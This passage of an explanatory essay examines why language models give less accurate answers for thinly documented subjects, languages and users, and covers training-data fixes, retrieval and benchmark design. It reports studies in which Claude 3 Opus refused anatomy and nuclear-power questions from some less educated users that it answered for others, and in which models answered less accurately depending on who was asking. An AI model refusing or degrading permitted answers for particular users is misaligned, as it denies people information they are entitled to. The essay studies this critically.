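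It is less clear that disadvantaged people in particular get less accurate answers. When the asker was described as credulous, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the harder short factual questions fell from 31.5 to 14.5 percent, but it fell almost as far, to 16.0 percent, when the asker was described as a skeptic who demanded primary sources. Claude 3 Sonnet gave senior experts slightly fewer right answers than school pupils on the same questions. Neither the credulous nor the skeptical description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy much on popular trivia. The asker's identity may therefore matter most where the model's recall is already unreliable, which would make the effect worse for thinly covered subjects. However, Akpinar and colleagues did not report how many of the lost correct answers became refusals and how many became fabrications.

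*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's internal activity to look for the cause. The researchers told Llama 3.3 that the user belonged to one of 18 groups, such as high-school graduates, Muslims or the unemployed, and its accuracy on the misconceptions varied by up to 3.8 percent. A small program that read the model's internal activity could tell true answers from false ones 86 to 87 percent of the time for every group. The model therefore seems to have had the same knowledge for each group but to have used it unevenly in its answers. When the researchers removed irrelevant personal details from the questions, the variation between groups fell by about three-quarters on average across three models and four tests.

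A question's wording can affect accuracy even when the prompt includes no biography. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and rephrased them in other dialects. Accuracy fell by 5 to 20 percentage points for Singaporean and African American English. Some of that drop comes from using only questions the models had already answered correctly, since rewording those could only lower the score. But average accuracy also fell on the full set of questions.

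The best evidence on less fluent English concerns writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens had a model translate Chinese users' requests into English at four levels of proficiency. Across 34 open models, response quality was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale for each one-level rise in an aspect of fluency. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. The tasks included editing and fiction, so the results don't show whether less fluent users get more false statements.

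### Election questions in English and Spanish

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on questions that real voters might ask. In June 2026 they asked each model 15 questions about voting in each of ten American states, in English and in Spanish, with web search available. Analysts compared the answers with official sources.

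In English, 71 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent in Spanish. Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 12 percent of the total in English and 18 percent in Spanish. The rest of the gap, about 10 of the 16 points, came from accurate answers that left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. On whether people could vote by mail, only 42 percent of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 points lower than in English.

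The study doesn't provide a hallucination rate. Its category for inaccurate answers combines invented requirements with other mistakes, and many of the inaccurate answers were correct in an earlier year. For example, five of the six models gave the deadline for Arizona voters to fix a problem with their signature as five business days after the election, which was the old rule. The limit for 2026 is five calendar days.

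The choice of model mattered more than the language. GPT-5.5 gave complete answers 89 percent of the time in English and 82 percent in Spanish. A voter who asked it in Spanish was more likely to get a complete answer than one who asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark in English, whose rates ranged from 61 to 66 percent. ISD asked each question only once per model and language. It also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the rates for an average state may be better.

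According to ISD, De la Fuente has suggested that models are less precise in Spanish because fewer sources exist. This may be part of the reason, but the models cited a similar mix of sources in both languages, and a chatbot can search in English for a Spanish speaker. Answers that cited no sources were especially poor. About a third were complete overall, and fewer than one in ten in Spanish. Literal translation also caused errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

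The language gap nearly disappeared when the researchers asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections. The models refuted 91 percent of the claims in English and 89 percent in Spanish. News organizations have covered many of them at length.

### Who notices a mistake?

An error does less harm if the reader recognizes it. Most participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. One relied on whether the phrasing sounded odd, which would not expose a well-written fabrication.

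Local knowledge could therefore offset some of the disadvantage in the question-mix calculation. If a resident of a thinly covered region and an outsider each ask 100 questions, the resident might ask 50 about thinly covered subjects and get 20 wrong answers on them, while the outsider asks 10 and gets four. If the resident recognizes three-quarters of those errors and the outsider none, five mislead the resident and four mislead the outsider. These numbers are invented too, and the resident's advantage would be much smaller on facts that few people know from experience. A lifelong resident of Kano who can spot a wrong name for its emir would probably not notice a wrong child mortality rate.

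People also tend to ask about things they don't know. A newly registered voter has no reason to doubt a wrong deadline, and a reader without a library or reliable internet connection has little to check it against. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that misinformation may reach the people least able to identify it, which is plausible, but their study did not test real users.

### Is uneven accuracy unjust?

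One argument that this disparity is unjust concerns who gets written about. Editors, publishers and journalists decide which lives and places to record, and developers decide which of those records to train on. People who had little say in these decisions get worse answers about their own communities, and outsiders who ask about those communities are also misinformed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call the unequal distribution of reliable information an *allocation harm*, and the mocking of users' speech a *representation harm*.

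The argument is most convincing where a model can answer a question but does so only for some users. On subjects including anatomy and nuclear power, Claude 3 Opus refused to answer some questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia that it answered for others. A shortage of text can't excuse this, since the model was able to answer. If nobody has published a fact, a developer can't supply it to anyone, and the unfairness began with what was published. The developer is still responsible for whether the model responds with "I don't know" or a fabrication.

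An uneven model may still be better than what people had before. Only a quarter of the teachers in Sierra Leone used web search for their work at least monthly, while 53 percent used the chatbot in an average 30-day period. Mobile data is expensive there, and loading one search result took about 3,100 times as much data as a chatbot reply. Only 2 percent of the search results came from Sierra Leonean websites. Björkegren and colleagues asked 25 teachers from around the world to rate replies and search results without knowing which was which. They found inaccurate information in 10 percent of the chatbot's replies and 31 percent of the search results, even though the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now an old model.

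The comparison is somewhat unfair to search. Each rater saw the text of only one result, whereas a person searching can compare several. Some raters also marked a result as inaccurate because it didn't answer the question. The raters were not local, and for confidentiality the researchers left out the three queries that named Sierra Leonean people, places or organizations. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can help with the ordinary school curriculum, which is well covered, but it offers little evidence about subjects that are poorly covered.

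The reply also doesn't address the complaint about fairness, since a teacher in Sierra Leone can be better informed than she was last year and still get worse answers than a teacher in Ohio. And a search engine may be the wrong comparison for local questions. If the teacher wants to know who founded her school, she can ask an older colleague. A chatbot that invents a name is worse than that colleague, even if it explains general topics like photosynthesis well.

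## Can better training data fill the gaps?

If thin coverage leads models to fabricate, more text about neglected subjects should help. Smith and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much a topic needs. They take the formula they fitted to scholarly references, set quality to one half, and solve for *S*, the number of works on the topic:

$$\log_{10} S = \frac{5.19 - 1.48\log_{10} P}{0.46}$$

For a model with 70 billion parameters, 1.48 times the logarithm of *P* is 2.73. Subtracting this from 5.19 leaves 2.46, and dividing by 0.46 gives 5.35, or about 220,000 works. A model with 405 billion parameters needs only about 780. (Smith and colleagues describe the result as the increase a topic needs, but the formula gives the total.)

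The rarest topic, school dropout prevention in rural areas, has 32 works. The larger model would need about 24 times as many to reach a quality of 0.50, and the smaller one nearly 7,000 times as many. Even with 405 billion parameters, a model would need about 47 million works to reach 0.90, roughly 40 times the literature on climate change. Reaching it by increasing model size alone would take tens of trillions of parameters.

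According to the same formula, extra text helps most with topics on which a model already scores around 0.50. Ten times as many works would raise a score from 0.50 to 0.61, but only from 0.10 to 0.15.

These are rough extrapolations from comparing topics, since nobody added works and measured the change. A new paper also tends to introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones, so a model may need far fewer mentions of any one fact. Wei and colleagues' larger model, for example, could complete an invented biography almost perfectly after training on 16 copies.

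### Writing and translating articles

Volunteers can narrow a gap in Wikipedia, but slowly. Women's share of biographies on English Wikipedia has risen by less than five percentage points since October 2014, around when Women in Red began its work. Some of this effort probably benefits models, as Claude became much better at recognizing physicists after they gained Wikipedia pages, although other publicity may explain part of the improvement. The articles' content also matters. A campaign that counts only new articles rewards very short ones, which may only make a model more likely to guess.

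Other language editions contain much of the material that English Wikipedia lacks. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, analyzed more than 5.4 million research articles that Wikipedia cites and found that about 2.3 million, or 43 percent, are cited only in editions other than English. The share of missing facts could be lower, because English articles may support the same facts with different sources. Even so, editors could fill many gaps by translating, without new research. Translation students at the University of Edinburgh have done this as coursework for eight years, according to the university's *Wikipedia at 24*.

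Developers can also train on the other languages directly. For *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, researchers in Brazil took a model with 1.1 billion parameters that had trained on English and continued its training on Portuguese web pages. They tested it on 14 Portuguese tasks, scored so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens of English | 17.4 |
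| 2 trillion tokens of English | 20.9 |
| 1 trillion tokens of English, then 120 billion of Portuguese | 27.1 |
| 120 billion tokens of Portuguese only | 11.7 |

The Portuguese text raised the score almost three times as much as the additional English text did, although there was eight times as much of the English. But many of the tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, require little factual recall, and the researchers did not measure fabrication. Few neglected languages have 120 billion tokens of text. Portuguese makes up about 2 percent of the pages in a typical Common Crawl collection, far more than Amharic or Zulu.

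The same researchers found that a developer's filters can leave a gap in the training data even where text exists. Developers often use a small program as a filter to pick out educational web pages. On Portuguese pages, a filter built for English had an F1 score (the combination of precision and recall used in ListQA) of 0.48, against 0.77 for one built for Portuguese. A developer who applied the English filter to other languages could discard many of the most informative pages in those languages.

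### Repeating and restating scarce text

Developers could also show a model the same scarce text more often. Miao and Kearns tried this on bigram models by counting 312 of 5,000 training lines twice, which raised those lines' share of the training data from about 6 to 12 percent. In some cases, the double counting halved the share of false records in the output. The effects were largest where monofacts were most common.

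The extra copies also worsened calibration. The models became overconfident about the repeated lines, so they produced those lines more often and had fewer chances to invent something. When Miao and Kearns repeated every line equally, the probabilities returned to their original values and the reduction in fabrication disappeared.

The timing of the repetition mattered in larger models. The two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chat assistants, improved by 8 to 10 percent when the repetition came early in training but got worse when it came late. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models.

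Miao and Kearns suspect that repeating monofacts would work better than repeating random examples, but they did not test this approach, which matters most for coverage gaps. They also warn that a model may start mentioning the repeated facts where they don't belong.

Repeating training data indiscriminately can make a model worse. The Portuguese model improved when the researchers removed duplicate pages, which made up about 40 percent of each crawl. This is compatible with Miao and Kearns' results, because a developer can choose which facts to repeat, whereas web duplicates repeat them haphazardly.

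Restating a fact in different words seems to work better than copying it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023) trained models on invented biographies. When each biography had only one wording, the models could reproduce the text but mostly failed to answer questions about the person. With several wordings and sentence orders, they answered most questions correctly. Variety may therefore help the much larger models that Calderon and colleagues studied, which had stored many facts they could not recall when asked.

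Another language model can write the restatements. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024), Zitong Yang and colleagues started with 265 articles and books totaling about 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about how the people, places and ideas in each text were related. After training on this output, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model correctly answered 56 percent of multiple-choice questions about the source texts, up from 39 percent, with no access to those texts during the test. Training on the original texts alone did not help.

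Those texts averaged about 5,000 tokens each, which gave GPT-4 plenty to restate. A three-sentence article contains only a few facts, and a model that has to write hundreds of pages from it will either repeat itself or invent facts.

### Teaching new facts late in training

A cheaper way to add missing facts is *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on a finished model, often with questions and answers. But this can make fabrication worse. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked a Google model each question repeatedly and labeled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known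 before. Stopping the training early prevented most of the damage, but the model then learned few of the new facts.

One explanation is that such examples teach a model to guess as well as teaching it the fact. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the name of the biology professor's doctoral supervisor. The model knows nothing that would lead to this name, so the example also trains it to give a name confidently when it has no basis for one.

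Later work supports this explanation. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Katie Kang and colleagues found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those answers were "I don't know", the model declines to answer more often. *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* (2025), by Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues, reports that adding new facts through fine-tuning quickly corrupts the knowledge already stored in a model.

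Developers would therefore do better to add scarce facts in many wordings during the main training, and use fine-tuning to teach the model when to decline. Repetition may also reduce the risk of fine-tuning. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned models on invented biographies, which were all new to the models, and found that the models fabricated less when more of the biographies appeared several times. However, Miao and Kearns did not check whether the models got worse on facts they had already learned.

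### When machine-written text becomes training text

The quickest way to enlarge a small Wikipedia is to have software write or translate the articles. The Greenlandic edition shows what can go wrong. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed in two decades. Most of the articles were short or unintelligible, and people kept adding machine-generated nonsense, according to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the text of the decision to close the edition. A member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced the decision in September 2025, citing the risk of harm to the language. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, a site for editions not yet ready to stand alone.

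For a language with so little text online, Wikipedia can be a large part of what a model learns from. Mattia Zeba describes the resulting "doom loop" in Eurac Research's *Greenland*, drawing on a 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article. Poor translation software produces poor Greenlandic articles, developers train new models on them, and the next translations are no better. Zeba cites no measurement of how much these articles damaged a particular model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

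The loop also makes false statements harder to detect. A model that repeats an invented sentence it learned from a Wikipedia article is reproducing an error rather than fabricating one. A test that uses Wikipedia as its answer key would mark the sentence correct.

Larger editions have had similar trouble. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using language models. According to its job posting, it offers $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expects 5 to 20 articles a week. In 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, the Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu describes checking the first few translations on a list. Some had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. One draft about a French noble family cited a book page that does not mention the family. The check was too small to give an error rate,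 but Lebleu took the articles in list order rather than picking ones that looked suspicious.

Editors now block any translator from the association who gets four warnings within six months for content that fails verification and then adds more such content. They may also delete that translator's work unless another editor takes responsibility for it. The association has added a second language model to compare each translation with the original. Its founder says this supplements human review.

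On March 20, 2026, English Wikipedia's editors prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. Quartz describes two exceptions. Editors may use a model to copyedit their own writing, or to translate into English if they know the source language well enough to check the result. The German edition had already voted for a comprehensive ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

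The English rule does not apply to other editions, and the editions most at risk have the fewest people to enforce a rule of their own. The Greenlandic edition's only active administrator had to find and delete the nonsense alone.

### An encyclopedia written by a model

xAI's model Grok writes the articles in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company launched in October 2025. Grokipedia grew from about 885,000 articles to over 6 million by August 2026, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. English Wikipedia took about 19 years to reach 6 million.

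An AI-written encyclopedia like Grokipedia could in principle fill gaps that volunteers never will. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) found that it was good at digging up obscure details online but full of mistakes, and he suggests that Wikipedia could learn from its research. If the details are real, the best use of such a system may be to find sources for human editors to check.

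Slant is a further problem. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared 1,614 Grokipedia biographies of American politicians with their Wikipedia counterparts. In both encyclopedias, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the article's author seemed, but the effect was about twice as strong in Grokipedia. The study examined tone in articles about well-documented people and did not measure false statements, but it suggests that a model trained on Grokipedia could learn the slant of the model that wrote it.

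Errors about obscure subjects are also the least likely to be found. DiResta and Robertson report that millions of Grokipedia's minor pages have no visits at all, so no reader can notice a fabrication there. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them, and it stopped reviewing them for more than three months after April 24, 2026. About 13,000 suggestions were waiting when DiResta and Robertson counted. Grok has since resumed its reviews, according to Монахова's Russian news report *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*. The report mentions Barack Obama's and Musk's pages, which are among the most viewed on the site.

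Other AI systems already use Grokipedia as a source. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis that found about 356,000 citations to it in the answers of ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and similar products. That is about 1.4 percent of the roughly 25 million citations to Wikipedia, but Grokipedia was less than six months old.

### Where there is nothing to copy

All these remedies need a reliable source. An editor cannot cite a newspaper that never covered a town, and a model asked to restate an empty record can only make things up. Where no source exists, someone has to create one by interviewing elders, running a survey or paying a local reporter. This takes longer than editing a training collection, but it gives people something to read that does not depend on a model.

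Some gaps should also stay open. The biology professor may not want strangers to know where she grew up, and an encyclopedia has little reason to record it. The model should then answer the student's question with "I don't know", however much text developers could collect about her.

It is harder to say who should make such choices for a whole community. Speakers of a language can tell whether an article is readable, and they bear the consequences if it is not. The Language Committee gave some weight to speakers' views when it cited the seemingly negative attitude toward the project in Greenland. Outsiders who fill an edition with text they can't read have a weak claim to be helping, even if they mean well.

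But a community rarely has a single view, and its dominant group may leave others out. According to Eurac Research, schools, media and official institutions in Greenland use the west-coast standard, Kalaallisut, and speakers of the eastern and far-northern varieties have to learn it for public life. A Greenlandic encyclopedia run entirely from the west coast could exclude those speakers too. Officials anywhere may also prefer to keep a scandal or a massacre out of the record.

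A reasonable division of authority would let speakers decide whether their language should have an encyclopedia, which varieties it uses, and whether to publish knowledge they normally pass on only in person. It would not let anyone, including them, veto well-sourced facts about public events. Developers would still decide what to train on, and for small languages they could ask fluent speakers to check a sample of the text before using it.

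## Does looking things up help where sources are thin?

A model that can look a fact up doesn't need to have learned it, and this works very well for short questions about documented subjects. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5, with reasoning and web search, scored 95.1 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose answer key is wrong about 3 percent of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues found that GPT-5 got only about half of the same questions right without search. But SimpleQA includes only questions whose answers its writers could confirm online, so a search had something to find. The large open-book gains on ListQA and on the Cantonese and Bavarian questions have a similar limitation, because the researchers had already found the right page and gave it to the model.

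### Where a search can fail

Suppose the student who asked about the biology professor turns on web search. The assistant has to decide whether to search. If it searches, it has to write a query, get a ranked list of pages from a search engine, read one or more of them, and write an answer.

Thin coverage can cause a failure at any of these steps. A model that has seen the professor's name a few times may treat her as familiar and answer from memory. A model that has a search tool may not use it. In ISD's election test, every model could search, yet some answers cited no sources.

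If the assistant does search, it may not find where she grew up, either because no page gives that information or because the only account is a profile in a Korean newspaper, which a query with her name in Latin letters could easily miss. If she shares her name with a novelist, the novelist's pages will probably rank first, since search engines favor pages with many links from other sites, and the student may get the novelist's home town. The assistant may also find the right laboratory page, which has nothing about her childhood, and supply a town anyway. Qwen2.5 72B similarly built a false etymology for the Hiatamadl from a German article that contained little about the dance.

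These failures compound. If each of the five steps works 95 percent of the time, all five work 77 percent of the time. If the chance of a useful page appearing near the top falls to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the figure drops to 41 percent. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, which describes tests on BBC News questions in six languages, also reports that a mistaken name in the user's question makes a right answer difficult. This problem is presumably worse for obscure people, because few pages could correct the name.

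### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues' long conversations are a harder test than SimpleQA because the model has to make detailed claims and cite a source for each. The table gives hallucination rates, meaning the percentage of claims that are badly sourced or, for programming, the percentage of responses that contain invented code.

| Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
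|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped both models a good deal on average. Claude did slightly worse with search on programming, as did GPT-5.2 on law, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

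On the research questions, search nearly put an end to bad references. The share of claims with one fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Claude and from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2. Claims that the cited source did not support were much more persistent, falling from 83.9 to 29.5 percent for Claude but only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent for GPT-5.2. So about half the time, GPT-5.2 still attributed something to a source that the source didn't support. (The checking software agreed with human judges on 87.9 percent of these decisions, so the figures are approximate.)

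Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. Claude also cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. An encyclopedia page is easy to open and states its facts plainly. If this explains Claude's advantage, the advantage should shrink on subjects that encyclopedias neglect. The only source for those subjects may be a PDF, as it is for many of the Nigerian statistics in NaijaFacts.

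The study can't confirm this because the rates above combine two groups of research questions, half from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. Newer models may also do better. With search available, GPT-5.5 gave complete answers to most of ISD's election questions, though voting rules are on official websites, so sources on that subject aren't thin.

### Fact-checking claims from six regions

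Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, compared regions directly. They collected 100 statements from each of six regions, half true and half false, all published between 2017 and 2023. The true ones came from regional news outlets and the false ones from fact-checks by the news agency AFP. Three models labeled each statement true, false or unclear under three conditions: with no other text, with a tool for looking up Wikipedia pages, and with the news article or fact-check that settled the matter. An "unclear" counted as wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent for the Global North (here North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific) and then for the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the Middle East):

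| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 74.7 / 55.3 | 92.0 / 77.7 | 89.0 / 75.3 |
| Wikipedia tool | 42.3 / 23.3 | 63.0 / 34.0 | 88.3 / 72.0 |
| Correct article supplied | 99.7 / 97.7 | 99.0 / 98.3 | 99.7 / 98.3 |

The paper's headline figure, 29.5 percent higher accuracy for the Global North, is a relative difference averaged over the nine comparisons in the table. The average gap is 12.9 percentage points, but it combines very different results. The gap was 14 to 19 points with no other text and 16 to 29 points with the Wikipedia tool, but only 1 to 2 points when the models had the correct article. Retrieval therefore nearly closes the regional gap when it finds the right document, but not when it draws on a general encyclopedia.

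Access to Wikipedia made two of the models much worse, mostly because "unclear" verdicts became more common. They rose from 184 to 396 of the 600 statements for GPT-4o and from 49 to 285 for Claude. Outright wrong verdicts fell from 26 to 7 for GPT-4o and from 42 to 24 for Claude.

Coelho and colleagues don't divide these verdicts by region, but we can infer from the totals that the regional gap came mostly from caution in GPT-4o and largely from wrong verdicts in Llama. With the Wikipedia tool, GPT-4o was right about 57 more statements from the North than from the South. It gave only 7 wrong verdicts in all, so "unclear" verdicts must account for at least 50 of the 57. Llama's difference was 49 statements, and it answered "unclear" only 24 times, so wrong verdicts must account for at least 25 of the 49.

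The Wikipedia tool was also poorly suited to this job. It took the name of a subject and returned that subject's page or, if the page was too long, one section of it. To check some quotations attributed to Vladimir Putin about rich Africans, GPT-4o asked for sections of Putin's article called "Controversies" and "Racism and xenophobia", neither of which exists. It then read the section on his public image and correctly answered "false", but an encyclopedia article is unlikely to debunk a quotation that someone made up for social media. A search of African news sites might have done much better. The last condition, by contrast, favored the models, because the article supplied for a false statement was the fact-check itself and they only had to read the verdict.

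### When the page is in another language

Often a suitable document exists, but not in the language of the question. Many retrieval systems use an *encoder*, a model that turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, and rank passages by how similar their numbers are to the question's. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) found that systems usually favored documents in the language of the question most strongly, and also favored English. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved text.) With Arabic questions, one encoder scored 40.4 for Arabic documents on the study's scale of preference and 6.8 points less for Thai ones. Someone who asks in English about the Hiatamadl may therefore never get the Bavarian page that has the answer.

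The same preference appears when the model chooses which retrieved documents to cite. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports that models favored English documents when the question was in English and tended to favor documents in the question's language otherwise, which made their citations somewhat less relevant. In 28 of 48 model-language combinations, citations were most accurate when the document that should be cited was in the question's language and all the others were in English.

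The language of a passage also affects how well models read it. *MLAIRE* (2026) gave models passages with the same meaning in English and in the language of the question. For non-English questions, the English passage led to substantially fewer right answers and more replies in the wrong language. In Ki and colleagues' test, only the small models were worse at finding facts across languages, so the problem may mostly affect them.

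One remedy is to search in several languages and translate the results before the model reads them. Choosing the languages is difficult, because a rule that sends questions about Bavaria to the Bavarian edition and questions about Hong Kong to the Cantonese one would miss most of the articles in Pei and colleagues' test, which were about other subjects. Searching every edition avoids this problem but means more text to rank and more machine translation, which can add mistakes.

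WikiGap, a tool that Wang and colleagues built for human readers, finds facts in French, Russian and Chinese articles that are missing from the English ones. GPT-4o splits each article into short factual statements. For every French, Russian or Chinese statement, an encoder finds the three most similar English ones, and GPT-4o judges whether the foreign statement follows from any of them. If not, the tool counts it as missing from the English article, translates it, and displays it in a sidebar with a link to the original sentence. It found 69 facts about Peking duck in the Chinese article that the English one lacked.

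The 21 participants took a ten-question quiz on one dish using WikiGap and another on a different dish using Wikipedia's ordinary language links and Google Translate. They got 91 percent right in 12.4 minutes with WikiGap, and 73 percent right in 20.8 minutes without it. Much of this gain was built into the test, because Wang and colleagues wrote the questions from facts that the sidebar displays. The choice of languages also limits the tool. For injera, the Ethiopian flatbread, it shows facts from the French, Russian and Chinese editions but none from the Amharic one. One participant wanted to see the Tagalog page on Philippine adobo.

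The study did not test whether a language model answers better with these extra facts, though the method would suit one. The link to the original sentence would be worth keeping because it lets a reader check the translation. Two participants said that seeing the gaps made them trust Wikipedia less and rely more on chatbots, one of them because chatbots have everything "in one place". The results on ECLeKTic suggest that chatbots don't, since models often fail to recall in one language what they learned in another.

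### When to search

Searching every time is slow and sometimes makes answers worse. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues found that with retrieved text, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to nearly 30 percent of the questions it could answer from memory, or about 10 percent of all questions. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, so they set a popularity threshold for each type of question and searched only when a subject's page views fell below it. This raised the accuracy of their best system by about 5 percentage points.

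However, page views measure the popularity of a subject, and a fact about a popular subject can still be obscure, as Chad's child mortality rate is. Later methods use the model itself to decide when to search. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues had a model draft its next sentence and search if any word in the draft had a low probability. This would miss errors that a model makes confidently, such as the wrong founding years in Li's test. In *Search-R1* (2025), Bowen Jin and colleagues let a model learn by trial and error when to search and what to search for, rewarding it for a correct final answer. This reward gives no credit for declining to answer after a search that finds nothing, which is the same flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in most tests.

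The trade-off can be written as a rule. Let *r* and *w* be the chances of a right and a wrong answer from memory, and *r*′ and *w*′ the chances after a search. If a right answer is worth *v*, a wrong one does harm *h*, and a search costs *c*, then searching is worthwhile when

$$(r' - r)\,v + (w - w')\,h > c$$

For a well-documented subject, most of the benefit comes from the first term. If no page contains the answer, a search can't be expected to raise *r*′ above *r*, so any benefit has to come from the second term, meaning that finding nothing must make the model less likely to state something false.

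In the fact-checking study, GPT-4o gave 19 fewer wrong verdicts with the Wikipedia tool, but also 193 fewer right ones. Even if searching were free, the tool would be worth using only if a wrong verdict did more than ten times as much harm as a right one did good.

### After an empty search

Much of that loss was avoidable. For at least 193 statements, GPT-4o gave the right verdict from memory but not after consulting Wikipedia. The instructions allowed only a one-word answer, so the model couldn't separate what it had learned in training from what it could confirm. A longer answer could state that the claim is probably false, based on the model's training, but that Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

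An answer of "unclear" with no explanation can also mislead people. In an experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024), people became more likely to believe false headlines when the AI fact-checker was unsure about them.

An assistant should therefore say what it searched and what it found. For the biology professor, it could report that it found her laboratory page and two author lists, but nothing about where she grew up. If it searched only in English, it should say that too, particularly for a place where people mostly write in another language. A user who reads "I found no record of a clinic in this village" may conclude that the village has no clinic, even though the health ministry lists one on a page in Amharic.

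## How should models be tested so that the gaps show?

People who test models can only check what someone has documented, and search tools have the same limit. Many testers take their questions and answers from Wikipedia, so their tests can't measure how reliable a model is on subjects Wikipedia leaves out.

Even tests of obscure subjects have this problem. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, most of them little known. Few of the rivers in Wikidata qualified for the test:

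| Rivers | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In Wikidata | 426,449 | 100 |
| With an English name | 330,789 | 77.6 |
| With an English Wikipedia article | 40,914 | 9.6 |
| With an article that editors have not marked as too short | 17,783 | 4.2 |

The researchers dropped the short articles because they contained too little to check a reply against, so even the least popular rivers in the test are among the best-documented 4 percent. The "lower tier" in *ShadowBench* (2026) is similarly limited to actors, tennis players and technology subjects with a fact box and at least 15 sentences of text on Wikipedia.

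*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a statement inconsistent with a model's training data or prompt, rather than as a false statement. It uses questions written from Wikipedia because most advanced models have presumably trained on it, so a wrong answer is unlikely to mean that the fact was missing from the training data. This is a sensible way to test whether models recall their training data, but it can't measure how they behave on subjects that their training data barely covers.

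A checker that relies on Wikipedia or the web may also reject true claims that nobody put online. Suppose a model makes claims about two novelists, one famous and one obscure, and 80 percent of its claims about each are true. If the checker finds evidence for all the true claims about the famous novelist but only 60 percent of those about the obscure one, it will report 80 percent accuracy for the famous novelist and 48 percent for the obscure one. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge a similar risk in ListQA, where a model loses marks for naming a correct item that is missing from the Wikipedia table behind the question.

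The evidence used to check claims can change the measured gap considerably. When Braslavski and colleagues checked GPT-5's claims against each river's own article, the article supported 74 percent of claims about the most popular rivers and 50 percent about the least popular. When they added pages from a Wikipedia search, the figures were 66 and 53 percent, so the gap shrank from 24 points to 13. The rise for obscure rivers probably reflects true claims that were missing from their short articles. The fall for popular rivers looks like a fault in the checker. It used only the five highest-ranked paragraphs, so the extra pages may have displaced the paragraph that supported a claim.

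### Averages that hide a gap

A test can include every region and still hide a gap in its average. About 78 percent of ListQA's questions concern the United States, which supplies all of its North American questions. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on those and 25 percent on each of the other five continents. (These scores are invented.) The average over all questions is

$$0.78 \times 40 + 0.22 \times 25 = 36.7$$

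but if each continent counts equally, it is

$$\frac{40 + 5 \times 25}{6} = 27.5$$

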